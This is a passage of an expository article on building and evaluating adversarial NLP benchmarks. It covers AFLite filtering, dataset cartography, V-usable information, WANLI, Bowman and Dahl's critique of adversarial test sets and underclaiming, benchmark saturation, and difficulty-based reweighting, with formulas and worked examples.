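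AFLite then worked as follows. RoBERTa first learned the task from 6,000 of the questions, which Sakaguchi and colleagues then set aside. It converted each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. The program drew 10,000 of these at random, trained a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the embedding, and tested it on the rest. It did this 64 times with different random draws, so each item was in the test portion about 50 times. The item's predictability score is the share of those tests in which the classifier was right:

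$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for item } i \text{ when held out}}{\text{all predictions for item } i \text{ when held out}}$$

An item that 45 of 50 classifiers answer correctly scores 0.90, and one that 30 answer correctly scores 0.60. The program removed the 500 highest-scoring items with scores of at least 0.75, so it could remove the first item but not the second. It then trained 64 new classifiers on the remaining items, because a clue may stop working once many of the items that share it are gone. It repeated these steps until fewer than 500 items scored at least 0.75, which left 12,282 items.

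Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, supplied a theory for this procedure. Let $R(S)$ be the accuracy that simple classifiers can expect on held-out items from a set $S$. The ideal filter would find, among all subsets of the dataset $D$ with at least $n$ items, the one that minimizes it:

$$\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| \ge n} R(S)$$

There are far too many subsets to check, so AFLite approximates the solution by repeatedly removing the most predictable items.

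Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The points lay in concentric circles, which a linear classifier cannot separate, but three quarters of them also had extra features that revealed the correct label. In one version, AFLite reduced the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a more flexible classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

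With real text, it is much harder to tell whether a predictable item contains a shortcut. AFLite removed an item in which William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones "because he was very weak". Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that a model can solve it by matching a negative word to the less flattering description. But common sense gives the same answer, since the weaker climber would use the beginner wall. The embeddings come from a RoBERTa model already trained on the task, so a linear classifier may be using information about the sentence's meaning, and the predictability score would look the same in either case.

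Sakaguchi and colleagues' results suggest that the discarded items were useful. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, compared with 94.0% for people, but only after training on all 40,938 training items, most of which AFLite had rejected. When it trained on only the 9,248 items that passed the filter, it did no better than chance. The smaller number of items cannot be the main reason, because 10,234 items from the unfiltered training set were enough for 74.7%. If RoBERTa had learned only shortcuts from the rejected items, they should not have helped on a test without those shortcuts. Either it also learned something about the task from them, or the filtered test set still contained some of the same shortcuts.

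Filtering SNLI with AFLite lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%, and it also lowered human accuracy, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items.

The filtered items worked well as training data when there were enough of them. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 filtered SNLI items and tested it on HANS, a dataset in which the two sentences in each pair share many words. They used only the pairs in which the first sentence does not entail the second. On one of HANS's three types of pairs, the model scored 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all 550,000 SNLI items and 19.6% after training on a random 182,000.

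WinoGrande is also harder than HellaSwag to answer without the question. In Chizhov and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B on WinoGrande fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is chance level, when the question was removed. They attribute this to the format, in which the answers are single words that contain almost nothing to exploit. This test would not detect a shortcut like the one in the climbing question, because that clue is in the question itself.

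### Dataset cartography

AFLite reduces each item to one number and discards the items at one end of the scale. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) kept more information. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to the answer key after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They then summarized each item's probabilities with two numbers and used these to place the item on a data map.

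Let $p_{i,e}$ be the probability of the answer key for item $i$ after epoch $e$. The first number, confidence, is the average of these probabilities over all $E$ epochs:

$$\mu_i = \frac{p_{i,1} + p_{i,2} + \dots + p_{i,E}}{E}$$

The second, variability, is their standard deviation:

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{(p_{i,1} - \mu_i)^2 + \dots + (p_{i,E} - \mu_i)^2}{E}}$$

Here are three invented items over five epochs:

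| Probability of the answer key after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.956 | 0.030 | Easy to learn |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.014 | Hard to learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.279 | Ambiguous |

For the third item, the mean is 2.6 / 5 = 0.52. The squared distances from it add up to 0.388, so the variability is √(0.388 / 5), or about 0.279.

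"Confidence" here refers only to the answer in the key, so the model may be very sure of a different answer to the second item. "Ambiguous" also describes the model's behavior, and an item in that region may be clear to people.

On a map with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis, the items form a curve that bulges to the right. This is partly because a probability that averages close to 0 or 1 cannot vary much. Most SNLI items are in the easy corner at the top left. WinoGrande has relatively few items in the hard corner at the bottom left, perhaps because its builders checked the labels carefully.

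### Training on one region at a time

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande's unfiltered training data to see what the regions contribute. They tested it on WinoGrande's validation set and on questions from the original Winograd Schema Challenge, which other people wrote. The figures are average accuracies over three runs.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
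|---|---|---|
| All items | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third selected by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Third with the lowest confidence (hard to learn) | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the ambiguous third came within a point of training on the full dataset on WinoGrande and scored 1.6 percentage points higher on the outside test, a difference of only about seven of its 424 questions. Similar gains on other datasets are stronger evidence. In a question-answering task with more than 5,000 outside test items, accuracy was 83.9% with the ambiguous third and 81.7% with the full data. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the ambiguous third was ahead by nearly two points on a set of handwritten diagnostic items.

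WinoGrande has few items that the model never got right, so the hard-to-learn third, which has the lowest confidence, must also include many that the model sometimes got right. The good result for that third therefore does not mean that items the model never gets right make good training data.

RoBERTa learned the task from the most ambiguous 25% of WinoGrande, but with 17% or less it stayed at chance, even after several restarts. Random subsets worked until they were down to 1% of the data. When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of the 17% subset with easy items, RoBERTa learned again and did better on WinoGrande than with a random selection, although performance fell when they replaced too many. Sakaguchi and colleagues had seen a similar failure with AFLite's filtered training set. A model apparently needs some easy items to start learning, which is a reason not to discard them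 all.

### Errors in the answer key

Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that many hard-to-learn items were mislabeled. To test this, they changed the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training items, all from the easy region, and trained RoBERTa again. The confidence of these items fell sharply. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize the changed items by confidence alone, and it did so perfectly on a test with more planted errors. This was a favorable case, because a wrong label stands out on an otherwise easy item, and real labeling errors may be more common on tricky ones.

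The classifier was less reliable on the original data, but still useful. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande items and around 15,000 of more than 500,000 SNLI items. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the answer key or the classifier's verdict. On WinoGrande, they judged 67% of the flagged items and 13% of the unflagged ones to be mislabeled or ambiguous. On SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

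The WinoGrande percentage is based on very few items. Swayamdipta and colleagues say they sampled 50 from each group, which cannot be right because one group had only 31. The SNLI result does not have this problem, and some of the labeling errors are blatant. One item describes photographers taking pictures of a girl and is labeled as entailing that the photographer is taking a picture of a boy.

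Flagging is a way to decide which items people should check first. On these figures, deleting everything the classifier flagged in SNLI would also remove several thousand sound items. In WinoGrande, 13% of the unflagged items had problems, and there were over a thousand times as many unflagged items as flagged ones, so most of the dataset's bad items were probably unflagged.

### What a map adds to a wrong answer

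Suppose the three invented items have two answer options each, and someone tests the model after the fifth epoch. It gives the keyed answer a probability of 0.02 on the hard-to-learn item and 0.4 on the ambiguous one, so it gets both wrong. Someone writing questions to fool this model would count both items as successes. But the model had answered the ambiguous item correctly after two of the earlier epochs, and it had never come close on the hard-to-learn item. The map separates the two items and the hard-to-learn one is a better candidate for a check of the answer key.

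The separation is only partial. In one WinoGrande item in the ambiguous region, Kayla dated more people at once than Betty because someone was in an exclusive relationship. The key gives Kayla as that person, but it must be Betty. Conversely, an item with a correct key can fall in the hard corner because it is rare or requires an ability the model lacks. Maini and colleagues needed a second round of training to tell mislabeled examples from rare ones, whereas a data map comes from a single round.

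The map partly reflects disagreement among people. Swayamdipta and colleagues examined SNLI's development set, which has several human labels per item, and found that annotators agreed much more often on items with high confidence. Variability added little information about human agreement beyond what confidence already provided. So variability mostly reflects the model's own uncertainty, while low confidence can indicate that the item itself is unclear.

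A map also depends on the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues drew maps with BERT and several weaker systems. The maps had similar overall shapes, but the same item could fall in different regions. When they used only RoBERTa, the coordinates were fairly stable, with correlations of at least 0.75 between training runs from different random starts.

A more basic problem for benchmark builders is that the map describes how a model behaves on the items it is trained on, whereas a test should contain items the model has never seen. A builder can map a test set by training a separate model on it, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did with SNLI's development set to study human agreement. But the map then shows only how learnable the items are for that model, which may have little to do with how a much larger model would answer them without training on the task.

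Even a reliable map would not show which ability an item tests. Two contradictions may sit next to each other on the map because RoBERTa learns both at once, even if it learns one from the word "nobody" and the other from the meaning of the sentences. A benchmark of ambiguous items will probably contain fewer obvious giveaways, but someone still has to read the items to find out what they require.

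### Measuring difficulty in usable information

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) proposes a measure of difficulty that works on unseen items and gives some indication of why they are easy. The measure is how much of the information in an input a given type of model, $\mathcal V$, can use to predict the answer. For example, encrypting a film review removes no information about whether the reviewer liked the film, but it makes that information useless to an ordinary language model.

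The calculation requires two versions of the same model. One, $g'$, trains on the inputs and their labels. The other, $g$, trains on the labels with blank inputs, so it can only learn how common each label is. For an unseen item with input $x$ and answer key $y$, the pointwise $\mathcal V$-information (PVI) is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the blank input. If three labels are equally common, $g$ gives each a probability of 1/3. If $g'$ gives the answer key 0.9, the item has a PVI of about 1.43 bits. If it gives the key only 0.05, the PVI is about −2.74 bits, which means that the input has misled the model. The average over all unseen items estimates the dataset's $\mathcal V$-usable information, and a low average indicates a hard dataset for that type of model.

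A very low PVI can also indicate a wrong label. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one of the ten hardest items for BERT was "Cynthia chewed", which is labeled ungrammatical. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider that label wrong. Average PVI also differs between the regions of a data map, so PVI and dataset cartography partly measure the same property.

PVI is more informative than a map when one recalculates it with part of the input removed. On SNLI's entailment items, the full input gave BERT 1.19 bits on average. With the words in random order it still gave 1.13 bits, and the hypothesis alone gave 0.57, so almost half of the usable information was available without the premise. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, the texts contained 0.72 bits of information usable by BERT, and a list of 50 potentially offensive words accounted for 0.49 of them.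 A system could do well on such a test by looking for slurs but miss hateful posts that contain none.

This shows where in the input a model can find the answer, but only for the parts that a researcher thinks to remove. PVI also depends on the model. PVI values from different models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty from the answers of many test-takers.

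### WANLI: new items from the ambiguous region

A map can also be used to write new items. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, mapped MultiNLI with RoBERTa and took the most ambiguous quarter of its items as seeds. For each seed, they found four items with the same label and similar embeddings, and these often involved similar reasoning. They gave all five to GPT-3 and asked it to write more like them. In one seed, each part had a 5 percent chance of being free of defects, and therefore a 95 percent chance of having one. GPT-3 wrote a new pair in which 1 percent of the seats were vacant and 99 percent were occupied.

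Liu and colleagues wanted to keep only new items that were also ambiguous. They could not place these on the original map, because RoBERTa had not trained on them and they had no answer key yet. Instead, they took the saved versions of RoBERTa from each epoch, had them all predict the new item, and calculated how much the probability of each label $y$ varied. The largest of these values served as the estimate:

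$$\sigma^{\max} = \max_{y}\; \operatorname{SD}_{e}\!\left(p_{e}(y)\right)$$

Here $p_e(y)$ is the probability that the version from epoch $e$ gives to label $y$, and $\operatorname{SD}_e$ is the standard deviation across epochs. They kept the half of the generated items with the highest estimates, balanced across the intended labels. The same calculation could be used on a test set, since it doesn't require an answer key or training on the items.

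Two crowd workers then labeled each remaining item and could revise or discard it. Liu and colleagues kept a revision only when both workers had made one. Just 3.54% of the final items were revised, so the workers mostly supplied labels. In pilot tests, workers who rewrote too freely had reintroduced familiar artifacts.

The resulting dataset has 107,885 items, 5,000 of them for testing. RoBERTa models trained on WANLI did better on all eight outside test sets than models trained on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI. Liu and colleagues could not afford to build versions of the dataset that left out individual steps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the map, GPT-3's more varied writing or the new labels.

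WANLI's labels are harder to predict from the hypothesis alone than MultiNLI's. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI, both still above the 33% expected from guessing.

Some items that were ambiguous to RoBERTa were also ambiguous to people. In one example, the premise was that violent crime had dropped "by almost half" and the hypothesis was that it had not dropped by half. One worker labeled this pair an entailment and the other a contradiction. When two workers left an item unchanged but chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one of the labels at random, so a model can lose points on WANLI's test set for giving the label that the other worker chose.

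## The case that harder does not mean more valid

In Adversarial NLI, WinoGrande and WANLI, a model helped determine which items went into the test. Bowman and Dahl consider this the wrong way to fix benchmarks, although they agree that many have become too easy for models. When researchers proposed tasks for SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of language tests, the organizers had to reject most of them because BERT already did at least as well as a majority vote of crowd workers. Models have since saturated all eight tasks on which BERT did poorly. But Bowman and Dahl argue that a test can be hard for current models without measuring the intended ability, and that a good test need not consist of items those models get wrong.

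Bowman went further in a 2022 talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He approves of adversarial collection for gathering training data and analyzing models, but calls it "unfixably broken" for creating benchmark test sets.

### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl's criteria for a good benchmark are validity, reliable annotation, statistical power and a disincentive for biased models. The two use "adversarial filtering" for any method that selects items a model gets wrong, whether people write the items or a program picks them from a pool. Such methods clearly help with statistical power. Their effect on validity is mixed, they put reliable annotation at risk, and they do nothing by themselves about bias.

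A benchmark is valid only if a clearly better score on it is strong evidence that a model is better at the task. Its items must cover the full range of language that the task involves and test all the skills it requires. They must also be free enough of artifacts that a model cannot approach human scores without those skills. Keeping only the items that a model gets wrong can remove artifacts, because an item is dropped if a clue in it gives the model the right answer. But this also removes items that test skills the model has already mastered, even if the task depends on those skills. For example, workers trying to fool BERT asked fewer questions about dates. A test without such questions would not show that a later model had become worse at answering them.

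Reliable annotation requires correct and unambiguous answer keys. Bowman and Dahl cite a study in which about 20% of the items across several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous. Selecting examples that models fail on can make this worse, since a good model will often disagree with a bad key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that selecting images this way raises the share of label errors in vision benchmarks.

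Statistical power is a test's ability to detect differences that matter between models. A test can achieve it with a moderate number of hard items, but otherwise has to be very large. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even if annotators worked quickly for $15 an hour.

The last criterion is that a benchmark should favor a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them. Harder items don't ensure this, because a stereotype can still help a model guess the answer. Bowman and Dahl would add separate tests for particular biases and report the results alongside the main score.

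### How low scores can hide a faulty test

If a model with obvious weaknesses gets a near-perfect score, researchers have reason to suspect the test. They never get this warning from a test that consists of current models' failures. In Bowman's words, adversarial collection "guarantees that those test sets won't look broken", at least at first, but they may still have faults.

This is roughly what happened with Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa's low scores on the last two rounds look like results on a demanding test of inference, and Nie and colleagues discovered how much the hypotheses alone revealed about the labels only because they tested for it separately. High scores can also be slow to alert researchers to such flaws. SNLI had been in use for about three years before Gururangan and colleagues documented its artifacts.

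Bowman also objects that the target model determines what the test contains, which the builders should decide. The items can then drift away from the task. One passage in Adversarial NLI describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The writer's hypothesis was that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The key is entailment, because there are two films and the year was 2019, but the model predicted contradiction. Two verifiers agreed with the writer. The item is clever, but people rarely have to understand sentences like this one, and the key is now out of date because the films are 48 and 22 years old. Williams and colleagues, who list this example, found more wordplay in the second and third rounds than in the first.

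The same problem affects current benchmarks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a 2,876-item test of visual perception, used models to screen its candidate items. It acknowledges that the final set depends on those models, but does not name them or report how many items the screening removed. Readers therefore cannot tell which visual skills the screening removed from the test by dropping items the models could already solve.

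### Why any test-taker can score zero

Suppose a model answers 99% of a task's possible items correctly. If annotators build a test only from the remaining 1%, the model scores zero. A far worse model, one that is right only 60% of the time, also scores zero on a test built from its own failures, so the two scores don't reflect the difference between the models.

The difference between the models shows only in the number of attempts needed. With randomly chosen items, finding 1,000 failures would take about 2,500 attempts against the weaker model and 100,000 against the stronger one. This is why Bowman and Dahl accept contests that compare systems by how hard it is to find valid items that each one gets wrong. Such a contest measures something close to the fooling rate that Kiela and colleagues proposed.

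The score of a model that writers weren't trying to fool is also hard to interpret. Such a model will probably score very low too if it resembles the target model, but one that makes just as many errors overall will score 100% if its errors are on entirely different items. On the third round of Adversarial NLI, the BERT model from the first round assigned more probability to the correct labels than the stronger RoBERTa model that writers had been trying to fool. Williams and colleagues found this in every broad category of item they examined.

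Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, extends the argument to people. Many disagreements among annotators are matters of judgment. *Lost in Inference* (2024) discusses an inference item that 69 of 100 people labelled contradiction and 31 labelled neutral. A careful reader who answers "neutral" would be marked wrong under the majority label. Someone could build a test from such cases on which that reader scores zero, but nobody would conclude that the reader cannot understand English. Bowman infers that absolute scores on adversarial test sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

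For the target model, this conclusion is hard to dispute, provided that the test contains nothing but its failures. It is weaker for a mixed test. If a share $q$ of the items are the model's own failures and it answers a share $a$ of the ordinary items correctly, its overall score is

$$\text{score} = (1-q)\,a$$

A model that gets 90% of ordinary items right and every adversarial item wrong would score 45% on an even mixture of the two. Anyone who knows the mixture can work out the 90%, but all of that information comes from the ordinary items. Benchmark builders who combine the two kinds of item, as Kiela and colleagues recommend, should therefore report a separate score for each.

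Using several target models also helps if an item qualifies when at least one of them gets it wrong, because then no model has to fail the whole test. If all of them must get each item wrong, they all score zero. AFLite avoids zero scores by filtering with much weaker classifiers. Bowman points out that this kind of filtering can still distort absolute scores by any amount.

Checking the answer keys mainly weakens the part of the argument about people. If everyone agrees on every key, a careful reader should do well, but a model can still fail every item. A light check does not ensure even that careful readers do well, because an item whose label only 69% of people would choose has about a 77% chance of passing Nie and colleagues' two-out-of-three check. Writers can also label doubtful cases so that the model is marked wrong, and Bowman notes that common interfaces make this easy to do by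 accident.

### Underclaiming

Bowman uses "underclaiming" for research that makes the best AI systems seem less capable than they are. One way to do this is to cite a low score on an adversarial test without mentioning how its builders chose the items. Bowman found one paper that cited Adversarial NLI results to claim that language models ignore negation. But a collection of failures involving negation shows only that such failures exist. To find out how often they occur, researchers would have to test models on a representative sample of sentences with negation.

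For someone worried about worst cases, a single confirmed failure may be enough, since it can show that a medical system is capable of a dangerous mistake. But it is wrong to assume that the system will fail as often in use as it does in the test.

Underclaiming also occurs when researchers use old models as evidence about new ones. BERT scored slightly below chance on SuperGLUE's Winograd questions with only a few examples to learn from, while DeBERTa, a later model with a similar design, reached 96%. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed pretrained models, and none examined a model released after the summer of 2019.

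Some of the errors counted against recent models may be errors in the answer key. In 2024, *Lost in Inference* found that the largest models it tested scored no more than 70% on Adversarial NLI. It also rescored models on a subset of MultiNLI, replacing the original key with the majority label from 100 people per item, and average accuracy rose by more than five points. It did not rescore Adversarial NLI this way, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall there reflects a lack of ability.

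Bowman thinks underclaiming is dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that can see its system works has little reason to trust researchers who say otherwise, and may then ignore their warnings about bias. Governments and researchers may also prepare too late for the effects of more capable systems.

He proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Under this rule, anyone reporting GPT-3's low score on Adversarial NLI would have to add that the test consists of items that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa.

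### Building a test slowly

Bowman instead recommends collecting data "the hard, slow, boring way". Benchmark builders first decide which phenomena and kinds of text would be informative, then hire careful workers to collect a representative sample and check every item thoroughly. The test can be fairly small, and it no longer needs a large training set because pretrained models need much less task-specific training.

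Dataset builders can guide workers without letting a model choose the items. Writers for OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset, received a bonus for avoiding overused words and constructions. Experts can also add items where they see a gap. When people reasonably disagree about an answer, builders can discard the item or accept more than one answer. They can also have models predict how people's answers will split, though this requires many more human labels.

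Choosing the phenomena is harder. Bowman and Dahl warn that experts tend to favor phenomena that researchers have already studied, and they doubt that a suitable list exists for most language tasks. Bowman still sees a role for adversarial collection here. Annotators can attack a model to discover which phenomena deserve study, and builders can then collect the test data without the model. He also accepts using unqualified people as the adversaries, as in the reading test *QuALITY*.

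His example of the discovery step is the study by Williams and colleagues, in which a linguist spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 development items in Adversarial NLI with 40 types of reasoning. An item received a label only if that kind of reasoning helped determine the answer, so a date in the passage was not enough to make an item numerical. The hardest broad category for the models was working out references to people and things, such as whom "she" means. Among the numerical items, the models had the most trouble counting things mentioned in the text.

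The labels are partly subjective. A second expert labelled 200 of the items, and the two experts agreed on 92% of decisions about the broad categories and 75% of those about the finer ones. Most labels apply to few items, so much of this agreement could arise by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.34 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The study also shows why the frequencies in an adversarial dataset are a poor guide to what a test should contain. Numerical items made up 40.8% of the first round, 38.5% of the second and 20.3% of the third. They made up 39.7% of all the Wikipedia items, but 17.2% of the news items and 3.5% of the fiction items. The first two rounds both used Wikipedia, and the share fell only slightly between them, which suggests that the new kinds of text in the third round account for much of the later fall. Test builders can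 take a list of things to test from Williams and colleagues, but they need ordinary texts to decide how much of each to include, and another source for skills that the target models had already mastered.

Small tests can fail to distinguish models of similar accuracy. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a one-point lead over another model could easily be chance. A representative sample will also contain many items that are easy for strong models, and these items do little to separate those models. Smaller sets are therefore adequate only if the chosen phenomena are difficult for the models, and Bowman and Dahl themselves asked for benchmarks that are "much harder and/or much larger".

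### Careful benchmarks also saturate

Defenders of adversarial collection can reply that careful construction has not kept benchmarks useful for long. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. GPT-4 scored 38.8% when the benchmark appeared in November 2023. As of September 1, 2026, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the best model scored 95.45% and led the fifth-place model by the equivalent of three questions. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

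Akhtar and colleagues provide broader evidence, but it does not clearly favor either side. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. However, one of the group's examples of a lasting benchmark is *BIG-Bench Hard*, whose builders chose its tasks because earlier models had done worse on them than people, so careful curation alone can't easily explain why it has lasted. Larger tests were also less saturated, which seems to count against Bowman's small ones, but this is partly because the saturation index falls as a test grows, even if the gap between models stays the same.

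Regular updates are not a reliable remedy. *LiveBench* adds new questions to limit the chance that models have seen them in training, yet its top five models scored within 1.09 points of each other at around 79%, giving it an index of 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that adversarial collection may help benchmarks last, citing Dynabench, but they did not compare adversarial benchmarks with the rest as a group. *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose builders screened questions against leading models, had a low index of 0.22, although Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points on it in a single year.

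Bowman and Dahl never claimed that a valid test would stay hard, so saturation does not refute them. The more serious problem for their approach is that a team may spend a year choosing phenomena, recruiting workers and checking items, and finish after models have mastered the task. To avoid this, the team has to start with a task well beyond current models, which means judging difficulty before it has any items to test.

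## The case for measuring difficulty and controlling for it

A team that cannot predict how hard its items will be can still measure their difficulty after models have answered them, then compare models on items of equal difficulty. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, recommend this for benchmarks with added hard items. Like Bowman and Dahl, they think accuracy on such a benchmark is a poor guide to accuracy on the original distribution, the mix of items that the task presents before anyone selects for difficulty. But they argue that one can calculate accuracy on the original distribution from results on the harder benchmark, provided the hard items came from that distribution.

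### Accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose every item belongs to one difficulty level $h$. Let $p(i)$ be the probability of meeting item $i$, and let $R(i)$ be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The probability of an item is the share of its level, $p(h)$, times its share within that level, $p(i \mid h)$, so one can group the sum by level:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_i p(i)\,R(i) = \sum_h p(h) \sum_{i \text{ at } h} p(i \mid h)\,R(i) = \sum_h p(h)\,a(h)$$

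Here $a(h)$ is the model's accuracy at level $h$, and a plot of $a(h)$ against $h$ is the model's characteristic curve. Overall accuracy therefore depends on both the model's curve and the benchmark's weights $p(h)$.

In this example, two invented models take two benchmarks. The original benchmark has 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard items, and the adversarial benchmark has 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard.

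| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Original mix | Adversarial mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 20% | 80.0% | 42.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 75% | 40% | 77.5% | 55.0% |

Model A leads by 2.5 points on the original mix and trails by 12.5 on the adversarial one, although neither model has changed. Someone who has only the adversarial benchmark can still recover the 2.5-point lead by weighting each model's accuracy at each difficulty level by that level's share of the original mix. For model A, this gives 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 80.

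This requires knowing the original shares, so someone must measure the difficulty of a sample of ordinary items. Testing the models on that sample alone would not compare strong models precisely, because they differ most on hard items and a sample of 1,000 ordinary items would contain only 100 of those. An adversarial benchmark of the same size has 600.

The adversarial benchmark has only 100 easy items, which must represent 60% of the original distribution. If the two models' errors are independent, the recovered lead of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with 1.6 for a direct test on 1,000 ordinary items. Reweighting removes the bias, but in this example it leaves too much noise to tell which model is better overall.

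### The recovery condition

Reweighting works only if the distribution of items within each difficulty level, $p(i \mid h)$, is the same in both benchmarks, though the distribution of levels, $p(h)$, may differ. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues prove that the characteristic curves are identical under this condition, so one can convert accuracy on either benchmark into accuracy on the other.

A dataset builder can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose 80% of the hard pictures in a clothing dataset show shirts, of which a network labels 30% correctly, and the rest show bags, of which it labels 70% correctly. Its accuracy on hard pictures is 38%. If the builder adds enough hard pictures of bags to make the two classes equal, accuracy on hard pictures rises to 50%, and reweighting by difficulty cannot undo the change. Reweighting by difficulty and class together would undo it, since the same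 algebra works for any grouping, but each of the smaller groups then needs enough items to estimate its accuracy.

If benchmark builders keep only the items that model A gets wrong, model A's accuracy is zero at every difficulty level, and so is any weighted average of those accuracies. Reweighting therefore does not answer Bowman's objection that a test made up of a model's failures cannot measure how good that model is. For reweighting to work, builders would have to select items by difficulty level and draw at random within each level, whether or not a given target model failed them.

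Many measures of difficulty would work. For images, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues mention blur and clutter, which don't depend on any model. Where no such measure exists, they suggest using the average error of many systems, including ones that developers tried and discarded. They say these systems should use techniques from before the benchmark became adversarial, because the way its examples were selected could otherwise affect the difficulty scale.

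### The image experiments

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of a collection of earlier classifiers on it, and divided difficulty into five levels.

They set aside a quarter of each dataset as the original sample and built three adversarial versions. Half of the simple version came from the original sample, and the other half was made up of the hardest images in the remaining three quarters of the dataset. The balanced version was the same, except that it took equal numbers of hard images from each class. The double version also removed the easiest images from the original half. They trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and a simpler fully connected network on every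 version. They then tested each network on images from its own version and from the original sample, and repeated everything 20 times.

These are the average accuracies for the simple version. The last column contains the figures they calculated from the adversarial test alone.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training, original test | Adversarial training, adversarial test | Adversarial training, original test | Recovered figure for the original test |
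|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.71% | 97.85% | 99.04% | 99.07% |
| MNIST, simple | 84.65% | 70.94% | 84.19% | 83.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 90.32% | 80.21% | 90.74% | 90.13% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple | 78.34% | 57.34% | 75.08% | 74.32% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 77.11% | 69.05% | 76.69% | 76.42% |
| CIFAR10, simple | 43.24% | 26.60% | 33.84% | 33.58% |

For the convolutional network on CIFAR10, accuracy fell by about 8 points, from 77.11% to 69.05%. The adversarially trained network that scored 69.05% on the harder test scored 76.69% on the original images, so the harder test accounts for 7.6 of these points. The change in training accounts for the other 0.4, which is less than the typical variation between repetitions. The recovered figure of 76.42% supports the same conclusion without requiring a test on the original images.

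All the recovered figures for the simple and double versions were within 0.8 points of the measured ones. Five of the six for the simple version were slightly too low, possibly because the builders added the hardest images, which made even the hardest level a little harder than it originally was. The double version had no images in the easiest level, so recovering a figure for it also requires an assumption about accuracy there.

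Balancing the classes caused a larger error. For the simple network on Fashion-MNIST, the recovered accuracy was 78.75% and the measured accuracy was 74.97%. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues attribute the gap to the unequal numbers of each kind of clothing among the hard images. Balancing, though normally good practice, changed which images made up the hard levels, as in the example with the shirts and bags.

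The curves also show that the adversarially trained networks generally did better than ordinary ones on the hardest one or two levels and worse on the rest. For the simple network on CIFAR10, the losses outweighed the gains, and accuracy on the original images fell from 43.24% to 33.84% with the simple version of adversarial training and to 24.49% with the double version. The training sets were all the same size, so the hard images replaced ordinary ones. The loss might have been smaller if they had been added to the full ordinary set. Kaushik and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training data mostly lowered accuracy on other question-answering datasets.

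In these experiments, the hard and easy images came from the same pool, and the selection used the same difficulty measure as the reweighting. If the recovery condition held exactly, reweighting would be mathematically guaranteed to succeed, apart from noise. The results therefore show that small departures from the condition cause small errors, but that a seemingly harmless change such as balancing the classes can cause an error of nearly four points.

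### One-parameter item response theory

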